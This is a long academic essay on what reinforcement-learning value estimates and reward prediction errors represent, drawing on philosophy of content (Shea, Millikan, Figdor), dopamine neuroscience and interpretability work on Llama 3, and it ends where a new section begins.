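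The question parameters appear in the update rule as well as in the designer's notes, and they determine which value estimates training will correct and which it will leave unchanged. On theories that derive content from what training selects for, this is a reason to count the parameters as part of the estimate's content.

### Changing the discount

At the original fork the discount makes no difference, because any reward comes on the next step. Suppose the passage on the right is longer and gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. With a discount of 0.9, going right is worth 2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.31, and the agent should go right. With a discount of 0.8, it is worth 2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.82, and the agent should go left for the reward of 1. The preference switches at a discount of about 0.84.

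The best available return therefore also depends on how the agent weighs later rewards, not just on the passage. "How good the state is" must mean how good it is for an agent with a particular weighting, or else refer to a standard of goodness outside the equations.

One can treat the discount as a claim about the environment. If a passage shut down with probability 0.1 after each step, a reward on the fifth step would arrive with probability 0.9⁴, and the expected undiscounted reward would again be 1.31. For a permanent passage, the same estimate could be an accurate account of discounted reward or a mistaken belief that the passage might shut down. The update rule is the same in both cases, so the usual view that the estimate is accurate depends on knowing why the engineer included the discount.

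The textbook definition also assumes indifference to risk. If going left gives a reward of 1 for certain and going right gives 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, both moves have value 1, yet many animals would prefer one to the other. Fox and Loewenstein point out that value functions exist only under assumptions such as exponential discounting and risk neutrality, which researchers have challenged for living things. They would rather ask what kind of value an animal's behaviour implies than whether its brain represents value in the classical sense.

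### Corrupting the reward signal

In a variant of the original fork, there is a charging point at the end of the left passage. The agent is a robot whose program issues a reward of 1 when the robot touches the charger. The robot learns a value of 1 for left and 0 for right. Then a fault reverses the signal, so the robot receives 0 at the charger and 1 at the bare wall on the right. The charger still works and has not moved.

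| Time | Estimates for left and right | As forecasts of the reward signal | As indications of the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1 and 0 | right | right |
| Just after it | 1 and 0 | wrong | right |
| After relearning | 0 and 1 | right | wrong |

Each of the two contents is therefore accurate in one case where the other is not. The fault also shows why the tracked feature is an attractive candidate. The relearned robot is, in a natural sense, mistaken about where to go, but its forecast of the signal is correct, so the mistake must be about something else.

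The feature is nevertheless a poor candidate for the content of a value estimate. If a third passage led to a can of oil that also gave a reward of 1, the robot would store the same number for it, so the number would have to mean something like "charger or oil". Whatever signal the robot uses to recognise the charger is a better candidate for representing it. The effect of training is another reason for doubt. After the fault, training moves the stored numbers towards the new signal and away from the charger's location, and this change counts as a correction under the training rule.

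A more developed proposal separates reward from what is good. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about natural agents, starts from a puzzle. Reward in a human or animal has to be simple enough to come from innate signals, but it is also supposed to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. If reward is just the innate response to things like food, sex and injury, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers that response (wireheading). If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a famous conjecture, we need to explain how the agent acquired those goals, and learning them would already require something to aim at.

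He answers that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this with vision, where a signal from the retina updates the brain's representation of depth, but the representation is about depth, not the retina. Similarly, the reward signal updates a value estimate that is about future basic value. Someone who stimulates their own reward signal produces misleading evidence, much as an optical illusion does.

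Formally, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each transition, and the agent receives only an observation o that depends on θ. If the agent learns by temporal differences and uses o where the usual rule has r, its table of values still converges on the right numbers provided that

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

so the signal can be noisy but not biased. If touching the charger has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimate settles around 1. The reversed signal violates the condition, and the robot converges on the wrong numbers. De Font-Reaulx's own example of failure is an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signal tracks sugar.

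This is hard to apply to a standard model-free agent because the agent cannot treat a reward as misleading. In the talk's example, a person wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less, so the value estimate changes without any new reward. The robot's table cannot change in this way. A reward of 1 changes it by the same amount whether the reward came from the charger or from the fault. The update would also be the same whether reward were evidence of value or value itself.

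De Font-Reaulx treats the standard setting as a special case in which the agent's target is the same quantity it learns from. We would need a further reason, such as the engineer's purpose in installing the reward, to say that the robot's estimates are about some other quantity. His account of basic value doesn't supply one. He says basic value need not correspond to anything in the world, because it is defined by its role in regulating motivation. But in the robot, the only quantities that regulate choice are the ones it learned from the signal. For agents this simple, the future reward signal is the better candidate for what the estimates are about. The evidential reading becomes plausible only when an agent can discount a reward because of what it knows about the source.

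### Description and instruction

The remaining candidate is an instruction. Shea distinguishes descriptive from directive content by what explains a system's success. A state has descriptive content when the system succeeds because a certain condition holds while the state is active, and directive content when the system succeeds because the state brings a certain condition about. A state can have both kinds of content, and Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A honeybee's dance is an example, since it correlates with the location of nectar and sends other bees there.

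An action value looks like another example, since Q(fork, left) = 1 could mean both that going left will bring a reward of 1 and that the agent should go left. But errors in the number affect these two supposed contents differently. Suppose the correct values are 1 for left and 0 for right. Adding 10 to both would make the agent's forecasts badly wrong, but it would still go left because 11 is greater than 10. Changing them to 0.5 and 0.6 would introduce much smaller errors but send the agent the wrong way.

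No single entry amounts to an instruction, either. The 1 for going left leads the agent left only because the other entry is lower. If a third passage had an entry of 1.2, the agent would not go left, even though the entry for left would still be 1. This suggests that the entries are descriptive and that directive content first appears in the result of comparing them. Rafal Bogacz's model of decision-making in the brain computes the probability that each available action is the best one and acts when one of the probabilities passes a threshold. Shea similarly concludes that only the outputs of this model are directive.

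A purely directive reading also leaves out the kind of error that makes value estimates interesting. The instruction "go right" is not carried out if the robot's wheels slip and it goes left. The instruction is also bad advice at the fork, but explaining why requires mentioning the rewards, which it does not describe. Philosophers of emotion similarly disagree about whether the pleasantness of an experience is a command ("more of this!") or a representation of how good something is for the organism. Carruthers's *On Valence* defends the representational view for human and animal feelings. The comparison with the agent's stored numbers is only an analogy, but they also fit that view better.

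Actor-critic agents come closer to separating directive from descriptive states. The actor's output is directive because its function is to produce a move, and the agent succeeds because the move occurs. The critic's estimate affects action only through learning, where it is useful because it approximates the return, so it is descriptive. This does not settle whether the actor's output is a representation at all. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) notes that philosophers have concentrated on descriptive content, and asks what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation as well as a cause.

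How accurate the critic must be depends on where the training procedure uses its estimate. Suppose the actor still chooses at random at the fork, and the critic holds the correct value of 0.5. Going left produces a prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which strengthens left, and going right produces −0.5, which weakens right. If the critic holds 2 instead, the errors become −1 and −2, so each move becomes less likely whenever the actor tries it. But right is weakened more than left, and the average push towards left is exactly the same as before, so the wrong estimate makes learning more erratic without misdirecting it.

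One step earlier, the same mistake does misdirect the actor. Suppose the actor can either enter the fork or take a reward of 1.2 that ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, the training procedure credits entering the fork with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the actor learns to enter, although no policy could get more than 0.9 by entering. This continues until the critic's training corrects the estimate of 2. In this second use, the estimate stands in for rewards that the agent has not yet received. If an internal state's content is whatever has to be true for its use to succeed, this is the use that supports reading V(fork) as a forecast.

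### Learning without stored values

A policy-gradient agent has no critic, and some neuroscientists see this as a way out of a long argument. The evidence that brains store action values is weaker than it once seemed, and critics have proposed that policy-gradient models can explain animal behaviour without them. Fox and Loewenstein made their point that such agents need values to learn, though not to act, in reply to this proposal. They base it on the policy-gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change a policy's weights w so as to increase the expected return J:

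∇J(w) = E[Qπ(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

A policy-gradient update is the product of two factors. The first is the action's value, and the second is the change in weights that would make the action more probable. The value determines how much of that change to make. REINFORCE uses the sampled return in place of the value.

Fox and Loewenstein also explain why researchers overlook this. Behavioural experiments often use "bandit" problems, where a single choice leads directly to a payoff. In these problems the expected reward and the value are the same, so the agent appears to learn from reward alone. The original fork is a bandit problem and would mislead in the same way. They argue that value enters the account because the agent's objective is to maximise expected discounted reward, so removing value requires changing the objective, not just the algorithm.

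This is convincing as a claim about what learning depends on, but Fox and Loewenstein go further and conclude that the agent "must still represent action-values" while it learns. Suppose the charger works only half the time, so that going left is worth 0.5. The return that REINFORCE uses after each trip is then either 1 or 0. It records exactly what happened on that trip but never equals the value, although the average over many trips approaches it. The theorem requires only that the updates be right on average, not that any state of the learner represent the value.

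In a footnote, Fox and Loewenstein mention variants that do not represent value directly. Such an agent keeps a fading trace of its recent choices and, when a reward arrives, adjusts all of them at once. They respond that a mathematical transformation could still recover the value. But that shows only that the information is present, which is not enough for representation on any of the accounts of content considered so far. So switching to a policy-gradient model may remove the representation of value from the learner, even though value remains part of the explanation of learning.

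### How the agent divides its situations

So far the list of states has been fixed, but changing it can change what the robot learns, even if the reward, discount and learning rule stay the same. Suppose the building contains two forks that look alike, and the robot visits them equally often. Going left gives a reward of 1 at the east fork, and going right gives a reward of 1 at the west fork. If the robot's table has one row for both forks, it learns a value of 0.5 for each move and can collect no more than half of the rewards. If each fork has its own row, the robot learns 1 for the rewarded move and 0 for the other, and it collects every reward.

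The 0.5 is the correct average over the forks that the robot groups together, but it is wrong for each fork individually. Whether a value estimate is wrong therefore depends on how the agent groups its situations, as well as on the policy and the discount.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that in humans and other animals these divisions are also part of what the agent values. In one of her examples, Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks will help them most. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, and picks double-pane because they are slightly safer for birds. He knows that the coating matters much more, but he doesn't use it to divide up his options. On a theory that locates values only in reward or value estimates, Hamza cares fully about birds and has set up the problem badly. Aronowitz says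 he is ambivalent, because the distinctions he draws when he plans are not those of someone who cares about birds.

Aronowitz's argument relies on the claim that the divisions people make contain information about their values that we could not derive from their current rewards. In another example, a woman who has given up her religion still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. We can also understand where such divisions come from, including a person's past, culture and language. One experiment found that French speakers tend to mark a new event when a moving object changes direction, while German speakers do not. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions partly make up our values and do not merely reflect them.

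There is clearer evidence that the ways people divide up possibilities have independent sources than that these divisions count as values. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that tests whether past values survive in the divisions. One could also describe Hamza as inattentive without losing anything his behaviour reveals. Aronowitz replies, in effect, that her description offers a further remedy. If values lie partly in the divisions, a person who has picked up a bird lover's distinctions by habit has some reason to start caring about birds, which gives us a way to learn better values. She admits she isn't sure whether this verdict is intuitive.

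She also allows that "mere reflection" may be the right view of some artificial agents. Imagine designing one robot to trim the hedges of a maze, another to find the way out, and another to clear the paths. The designers fix the reward first and then choose the representation c that maximises

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected return of the best plan that uses the representation, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. The trimmer needs the height of the hedges, the navigator needs a floor plan, and the clearer needs the weights of objects. An observer could guess each robot's task from its representation, but only because the task determined the representation.

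The robot with one row for two forks is a similar case. It can't tell the forks apart, so it would be strange to say that it values them equally. Networks that learn their own features are harder to classify, because training on reward helps determine which distinctions they draw. If a network trained on one reward and then another kept distinctions from the first stage that didn't help with the second, it would resemble the woman who still asks "meat or dairy?". *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes a framework in which an agent's description of states and its sense of which states are desirable emerge together from its goal.

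### When an accurate prediction is knowledge

Some reinforcement-learning researchers hope to express everything an agent knows as predictions of the same kind as value estimates. For example, an agent might predict whether it would touch something if it moved forward, then use that prediction to learn further predictions about what is to its left or right. Kearney and Pilarski ask when such predictions count as knowledge. They start from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, but set aside the belief condition. They treat a prediction as true to the extent that it matches the return the agent later observes.

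Accuracy on one occasion is not enough. Training usually begins with arbitrary numbers, so a critic might start with 0.5 for the fork. That is the correct value for an agent that moves at random, but the critic has not yet learned anything. Kearney and Pilarski argue that accuracy over many occasions is not enough either, drawing on Alvin Goldman's case of the barn façades. A driver looks at a real barn and believes it is one, but the surrounding countryside is full of painted fronts that would have fooled her. Her belief is true, but many philosophers deny that she knows she is looking at a barn.

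The two forks produce the same situation. A robot that has visited only the east fork stores 1 for going left, and that estimate is accurate as long as the robot stays there. But the robot can't tell the forks apart, so across the whole building the same estimate is wrong half the time. The estimate's reliability depends on which states we test it on, and, as Kearney and Pilarski argue, nothing in the world favors one set of states over another.

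They also found a case in which the more accurate prediction was clearly the worse one. Using recordings of a person operating a robotic arm, they trained two predictions of the elbow's angle with a discount of 0.99, which gave them a horizon of about two and a half seconds. The predictions differed only in the features available to them. One rose and fell before the angle did. The other followed the current angle, yet it had the smaller error both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

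*What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) shows how such a mistake spreads. An agent moving around a walled pen in the game Minecraft learned to predict whether it could touch a wall in front of it. One version of the prediction used pixels from the agent's view. The other had a single constant input, so it could not distinguish one place from another and predicted a wall only once the agent was already touching one. The constant version scored better on the standard measure of learning error.

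The researchers then used each version as the signal for two further predictions, about walls to the left and right. With the constant version as the signal, the agent predicted a wall on its left even as it turned away from that wall. The error measure differed little between versions. The difference became obvious only when the researchers compared the predictions with the true layout of the pen, which they could do because the pen was simple.

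Kearney and colleagues suggest examining how the agent learns instead. Their algorithm adjusts a separate learning rate α for each feature and lowers it as the feature's weight w becomes stable. A feature with a large weight and a small learning rate is probably relevant to the prediction, so they score features by |w|/α. This score separated the useful predictions from the useless ones at both levels, which the error measures had failed to do.

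It is a sensible addition to accuracy because it requires the estimate to depend on features that bear on what it predicts. A lucky starting value would fail that test. It would not help with the barn façades, because the robot's features in the east fork are perfectly relevant to its reward, and the west fork has had no chance to affect its learning. The test in Minecraft was also easy, since the researchers had designed one of the two predictions to be useless and knew which one.

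## What a prediction error is about

An agent keeps a value estimate for later use, but discards a prediction error after using it once to update the estimate. It also needs an estimate before it can calculate an error. So if the error represents anything, the obvious candidate is the estimate, rather than the corridor or the charger.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, defends a view of this kind about animal brains. He argues that certain dopamine-releasing neurons carry metarepresentations, which are representations of what other representations represent. Many researchers regard metarepresentation as a sophisticated ability. Shea notes good evidence that dolphins and certain primates can represent their own mental states, but whether any other species can is controversial. Dopamine prediction errors occur in humans, monkeys, rodents and perhaps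 insects, so if Shea is right, metarepresentation is much more common than that debate suggests.

### Shea's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry a reward prediction error, which affects what the animal goes on to choose.
2. The animal also has a representation of the reward that a given action brings on average.
3. The error signal is correct only if the content of that representation differs from the current feedback, and by the amount signalled.
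4. A state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation.

It follows that the error signal is a metarepresentation. The fourth premise sets a fairly strict test, because a state can be about a representation without being about its content. A blog post on Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), illustrates this with a price tag. A remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag as an object. A remark that the price is lower than last week is a metarepresentation, because it is about what the tag represents. The test does not require the animal to have any concepts, including a concept of representation.

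Shea gives the prediction error both descriptive and directive content. Suppose an animal's estimate for pressing a lever is 0.5 units of juice, and it gets 1. The error's descriptive content is that the estimate is 0.5 below the current feedback, and its directive content is that the estimate should rise in proportion to that difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.55.

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) restates the argument in terms of what makes learning succeed. In this version, the signal's content is that a prediction was wrong by a certain amount. When this content is accurate, the resulting revision improves predictions, so we need to mention the content to explain why the revision works.

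Pain and Mann extend the argument to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input using a hierarchy of internal models. Each model predicts activity at the level below, and the lower level sends back an error when its input doesn't match. The higher model then adjusts itself, or the animal acts to make the prediction come true. Pain and Mann regard such a brain as an actor-critic system with many tasks, since it predicts anything the animal might encounter rather than only reward. If the error signal in an actor-critic agent is a metarepresentation, they see no special reason to deny that the one in the hierarchy is too. They acknowledge that the actor-critic error is about a stored estimate, whereas the error in the hierarchy is about the prediction that a model issued, not about the model. They also don't consider it settled that brains contain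 such hierarchies, so dopamine remains the better supported case.

### Two calculations

The phrase "the prediction was wrong by a certain amount" can mislead, because an agent can get a prediction error even when its estimate is correct. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and nothing follows. An agent that has learned the correct estimate, 0.5, will still get an error of 0.5 when the reward comes and −0.5 when it doesn't. If the error represents the estimate as wrong by that amount, it is false on every trial, even though the agent is working correctly. The update also makes the estimate slightly worse, changing it from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45 if the learning rate is 0.1.

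In Shea's second premise, the estimate represents average reward, so 0.5 was right even though the lever never gives 0.5. Calling the estimate wrong each time would mean treating it as a forecast of the next reward.

The average of the errors measures how inaccurate the estimate is. If the estimate is 0.3, the two possible errors are 0.7 and −0.3. Their average is 0.2, which is how far the estimate falls short of the true value, 0.5. This is why learning works even though the individual errors don't measure the estimate's inaccuracy.

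The distinction matters for some training programs, which store past experiences and most often replay the ones that produced large errors, on the assumption that the agent has most to learn from them. With the random lever, the errors stay near 0.5 however much the agent practises, so such a program would keep replaying an experience from which the agent can learn nothing more.

The second calculation involves no chance. Take the corridor again, with a discount of 0.9, and suppose that the estimate for state 2 is correct at 0.9 while the estimate for state 3 is 1.5 instead of 1. When the agent moves from 2 to 3 it receives no reward, and the error is

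δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.45

The mistake is in V(3), but the update changes V(2). With a learning rate of 0.5, V(2) rises from a correct 0.9 to 1.125.

An error of 0.45 also occurred on this step in the original training run, when V(2) was 0 and V(3) was 0.5. The estimate for state 2 was then 0.9 too low, so adding 0.225 made it more accurate. In the present case, the identical error adds the same amount but makes a correct estimate wrong.

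A zero error can be just as misleading. After the step from 2 to 3, the agent enters the goal, gets its reward of 1, and lowers V(3) from 1.5 to 1.25. On its next pass, the error at state 2 is 0.9 × 1.25 − 1.125 = 0, because the two estimates are consistent with each other, even though both are 25% too high.

| Proposed content of the error δ | Random lever, estimate 0.5 | Corridor, V(2) = 0.9 and V(3) = 1.5 |
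|---|---|---|
| the estimate is wrong by δ | false on every trial | false |
| the reward just received differs from the estimate by δ | true | false, since the reward was 0 |
| the reward plus the discounted next estimate differs from the estimate by δ | true | true |
| revise the estimate in proportion to δ | an instruction the update carries out | an instruction the update carries out |

Shea's wording, that the estimate differs from the current feedback, is better than the stronger claim that the estimate is inaccurate. In his simplified model, each action brings its reward immediately, so "feedback" can mean just the reward. In an agent that learns by temporal differences, feedback must also include the next estimate, so the error concerns the contents of two representations rather than one.

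This surviving content can still be false. If a programmer accidentally reverses the subtraction, the error will be −0.5 when the estimate is 0.5 below the feedback, and learning will move the estimate further from the rewards. Noise in a nerve cell could have a similar effect. But only a fault in the comparison can cause this kind of misrepresentation, because an error signal calculated from false estimates in the table still correctly represents the difference between them.

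### Readings without metarepresentation

Someone who doubts that dopamine signals are so sophisticated could look for a simpler content. Shea discusses how one might deflate a metarepresentational reading, and considers work by the philosophers Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers on metacognitive feelings, such as feeling unsure. Such a feeling seems to be about one's own state of mind, but one can try to explain it as a response to the world.

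The simplest such explanation of prediction errors, that the signal represents a reward as better or worse than usual, fails at the start of learning. On the agent's first pass through the corridor, the error on entering the goal is 1. But entering the goal always brings a reward of 1, so this reward was no better than usual. The update still works well because the reward exceeded the agent's estimate.

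On a more careful reading, a positive error means that the reward was better than a weighted average of the agent's past rewards, with recent ones counting for more. In simple tasks the estimate is such an average (apart from its starting value), so the two readings agree. They differ when something other than past reward has set the estimate, as with the agent whose engineer mistyped the estimate for moving right from state 1 as 0.18. When the agent first makes that move, there are no past rewards for the error to be about. The error is still 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.63, and the update brings the entry closer to the correct value of 0.81.

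To learn correctly, a program needs the difference between two amounts of reward, which depends on what its stored numbers stand for. This counts against another deflationary reading, which accepts that the error is about the estimate but treats it as a fact about the vehicle, like the remark about the dot-matrix printer. On that reading, the error represents only that one stored number is larger than another. But a program might store its estimates in hundredths, so that 50 stands for an expected reward of 0.5, while rewards arrive in whole units. If it subtracted 50 from a reward of 1, it would get −49 and lower the estimate, even though the reward was higher than expected. It has to convert the units first and use the difference of 0.5.

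This is a good reply to someone who already grants that the estimates have content. It gives Ramsey, or Hutto and Myin, no reason to accept that they do, since they can describe the conversion as one more causal step. The case for metarepresentation can't be stronger than the case for the second premise. That case also doesn't extend to agents without estimates, such as the simplest policy-gradient agent, which has no prediction error to interpret.

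In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor raises a different objection to Shea. She agrees that prediction errors are about something, but she thinks they are evaluations rather than representations. A belief is supposed to match the world and sometimes fails to, but a prediction error is supposed to register a failure to match, so she thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the error itself matches anything. She worries that saying it matches a discrepancy would mean treating discrepancies as real things merely to save the theory.

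Figdor does allow that evaluations can be wrong. She calls a signal pessimistic if it encodes a larger difference than the actual one, and optimistic if it encodes a smaller one. Suppose an animal predicts a lion and meets an impala. The correct error signal is large. A signal that would have been correct for a young lion is optimistic because it encodes too small a difference, and one that would have been correct for a rhinoceros is pessimistic.

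This seems to be enough for Shea's argument. If the encoded difference can be larger or smaller than the actual one, the signal has a correctness condition, and that condition concerns the content of a prediction. Differences are not unusual things to measure. A gauge can measure the temperature difference between two rooms, and can get it wrong, without anyone having to decide whether temperature differences exist in addition to temperatures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "representation" means.

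Figdor is more persuasive on why a brain would signal differences. The part of a system that receives a signal already has an expectation, so it needs only how things differ from that expectation. In a world where fires never go out, a signal that there is a fire would carry no new information, and sending signals uses energy. The update rule V ← V + αδ works in the same way, since V is already stored and only the difference is missing.

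Shea's directive content faces a separate difficulty. Ward argues that many states that shape what a system does are only triggers. The firing of a nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract, for example, but she denies that it represents the command "contract". She counts a state as a directive representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour. By this standard, the error in temporal-difference learning looks like a trigger, because it always changes the estimate by αδ, whether or not the estimate gets better. The table's last row may therefore describe what the error does rather than an instruction it carries.

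The descriptive content also raises a worry about circularity. Prediction errors keep value estimates accurate, but if a prediction error is about the content of an estimate, the estimate must have content first. Pain and Mann reply that how a representation gets its content is a different matter from how it stays accurate. In the predictive hierarchy, they say, a model has content because its structure resembles the world's, and it may have some of that structure from birth. A model-free agent's estimate is a single number, so this answer doesn't apply to it. If the estimate gets its content from training, prediction errors drive the process that gives it content. But this is not a vicious circle, because the estimate gets its content from the fact that errors of a certain size changed it in certain ways, and the errors need not have had content at the time.

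Pain and Mann are less convincing when they claim that error signals also have content about the world. In their main example, someone wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. They assign the content "there is a sinister figure" to both the brain's predictions and its prediction errors. But the errors lead the brain to give up that hypothesis, so it is hard to see why they should share its content.

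### What dopamine neurons encode

Shea's first premise is about neurons, and evidence for it began to appear in the 1990s. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice, usually about a second after a light or sound. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived without this cue. When the cue came first, they fired in response to the cue but not the juice. When the cue came but the juice did not, they fired after the cue, and then their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

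This pattern is hard to explain if dopamine signals pleasure, since the neurons did not respond to juice that the monkeys expected. It fits the temporal-difference error closely, as Starkweather and Uchida note in their review of the theory. No juice arrives at the moment of the cue, so the reward is zero, and the error is positive only because the estimate after the cue is higher than the estimate before it. If the signal represented only that a reward differed from an expectation, the burst at the cue would have to be a mistake.

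Later experiments suggest that the signal also covers events with no value. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that brief changes in dopamine activity help animals learn that one neutral event predicts another. For example, an animal might learn that a tone precedes a light when neither has been followed by food. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) conclude that the dopamine error differs from the error in the model-free algorithm and supports learning about relationships between events more generally.

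Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman propose that dopamine signals errors in predictions of sensory features as well as of reward. If they are right, the estimate in Shea's second premise is too narrow, because the signal would sometimes concern a representation of what is about to happen, regardless of its value. His conclusion would still hold, since the signal would still be about the content of another representation. However, the system containing it would no longer be purely model-free.

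Some of the unusual responses may have another explanation. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, suggests that animals infer the value of a cue from their beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. If an animal has learned that a tone precedes a light, and then that the light precedes food, it can infer that the tone has value even though food never directly followed the tone. A dopamine response to the tone could then be an ordinary reward prediction error based on that inferred value. This explanation doesn't so easily account for learning that takes place before any reward is involved, which is why the results of Sharpe and colleagues are harder for the standard theory to explain.

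Researchers have also questioned the standard theory's claim that all dopamine neurons broadcast the same number. In environments with many features, different neurons respond to different features, although their responses to reward are more uniform. On a "vector" account of these findings, a large population of neurons describes the animal's situation, and each dopamine neuron reports the error for only part of that description. Suppose that two features contribute 0.6 and 0.3 to an estimate of 0.9. If, after discounting, they contribute 0.4 and 0.5 at the next step, and no reward arrives, the two errors are −0.2 and 0.2. The total error is zero, but each neuron still signals an error. Each signal would be about one feature's share of the estimate rather than the whole estimate.

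A more radical challenge is that dopamine may not signal prediction errors at all. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes a 2022 study in which Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a causal-learning theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this theory, animals learn by looking back from a reward to the events that came before it, and dopamine signals how closely a cue and an outcome are connected. If correct, the theory would undermine the first step of Shea's argument, because such a signal is most naturally about a relation between events in the world, not about the content of an estimate.

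In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) compared the two theories by training 30 mice with two odours. Water followed odour A 75% of the time and never followed odour B. The other 40% of trials had neither odour nor water. After five sessions the mice licked in anticipation when they smelled A.

The researchers then divided the mice into three groups. For one group, nothing changed. For the second, the blank trials delivered water 75% of the time without warning. The third group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. A common measure of how well A predicts water is the probability of water after A minus the probability of water without A. This fell from 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both groups that received extra water. A backward-looking version of the measure,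 based on how often A came before water, doesn't distinguish these two groups either.

The mice distinguished the two cases. Those that received the extra water without warning licked less after odour A, while those that received it after odour C licked as much as before. The researchers recorded dopamine activity in eight mice from the first group and five from the second, and it followed a similar pattern. The response to odour A dropped considerably when the extra water came without warning, and dropped less when it came after odour C.

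Temporal-difference learning can explain this. No water arrives with the odour itself, so the error is the discounted estimate just after the odour minus the estimate just before it. The estimate after A stayed about the same, because water still followed 75% of the time. But when water may arrive at any moment without warning, waiting between trials becomes more valuable, which raises the estimate before the odour and makes the error smaller. For example, if the estimate after the odour is 0.7 and the estimate before it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the error falls from about 0.6 to about 0.3. Announced water raises the estimate before the odour less, because another odour has to come first.

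This success depended on how the researchers modelled the time between trials. A version with no states for that interval predicted no change in the response to A. A version with a separate state for every moment of it predicted a drop in both groups. The version that fit best had an early state and a late state, with the animal becoming more confident over time that it was in the late one. A critic could object that a theory with such a free choice of states can fit almost anything. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection by training small recurrent networks, which received only the odours and rewards as input. The networks learned states like the ones in the hand-built model and reproduced the main results. Qian and colleagues conclude that the findings strongly violate ANCCR's predictions. The findings are good evidence for Shea's first premise in the brain region they studied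 most closely, where earlier work had found the most consistent error-like signals.

In some experiments, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward. This is puzzling, because an animal that knows the values of all the steps should find none of them surprising. To explain the rise, Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, suggest that the brain uses two systems, one of them model-based, and that the values this system infers contribute to the target of the update but not to the prediction that the brain subtracts from it.

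The corridor illustrates this idea in a simple form. Suppose a model-free system estimates the value of state 2 as 0.54 and state 3 as 0.6. Both estimates are too low, but they are consistent with each other because 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the usual error is zero. If a model-based system supplies the correct value of 1 for state 3, the error becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.54 = 0.36. The signal is then about the difference between the model-free estimate and a target that relies on the model-based one. Reviewers for *eLife* called the theory important and the results convincing. If the theory is right, the third content in the table above is correct for dopamine only if we allow the two estimates to come from different systems.

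### Errors inside and outside the network

This uncertainty doesn't affect the usual artificial agent, because its designers wrote the formula for the error. The problem is instead that the error usually exists only in the training program, and no unit in the network carries it. This is also true of the recurrent networks that Qian and colleagues trained, even though they used the networks to model an animal whose dopamine neurons are part of its brain.

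If Shea's argument applies to such an agent, the metarepresentation belongs to the network and the training program together, and it ends when training ends. An animal, by contrast, produces prediction errors for as long as it learns.

Neural networks also make an error's directive content less precise than it is for a table. An error at state 3 changes only that state's entry in a table, but it can change the estimates for other states in a network because they share weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its estimates are 0.9w for state 2 and w for state 3. Both estimates are correct when w = 1. If the reward at the goal is usually 1 but is 2 on one occasion, the error at state 3 is 1. A learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 1.1, which also raises the estimate for state 2 from 0.9 to 0.99. "Revise the estimate for state 3" therefore describes only part of the update. Training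 programs also commonly average the updates from many steps before changing any weights, so a single error may have no separate effect.

A prediction error could still arise inside a network that had to learn while its weights stayed fixed. For example, a recurrent network that receives its latest reward as an input can keep a running estimate in its activations and adjust it at each step. The designers' code would not contain the formula for that adjustment. Training might produce something like a prediction error because it is useful, and researchers would have to look for it much as neuroscientists looked for it in the brain.

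Demircan and colleagues reported such a signal in 2024 in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. They gave the model simple reinforcement-learning problems as text, so it could improve its choices only by using earlier parts of that text. They separated its activations into simpler features and found some that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Altering these features affected the model's later value estimates. Llama is not a model-free agent in the usual sense, since its basic training was in predicting the next piece of text. But the result suggests that a network can contain and use an error signal that nobody programmed.

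A close match with the prediction error δ is not enough to show that a feature is an error signal. Large rewards and large errors often occur together, so a feature that responded only to reward could also match δ in many tasks. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same reward after different estimates. A reward of 1 that ends the task should produce an error of 0.8 if the estimate was 0.2, but only 0.1 if it was 0.9. They can also look at steps that bring no reward but lead to a better state, where an error signal should be positive and a reward signal should be zero. The 1997 monkey trials allowed both comparisons, because juice came with or without a cue and cues came before any juice.

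## What can be read out of an agent's hidden states

Researchers looking for a prediction error inside a network can compare its activations with a formula, but they have no such formula for most hidden activity. However, in some tasks we can work out in advance what a network must encode to estimate value.

### When value depends on the past

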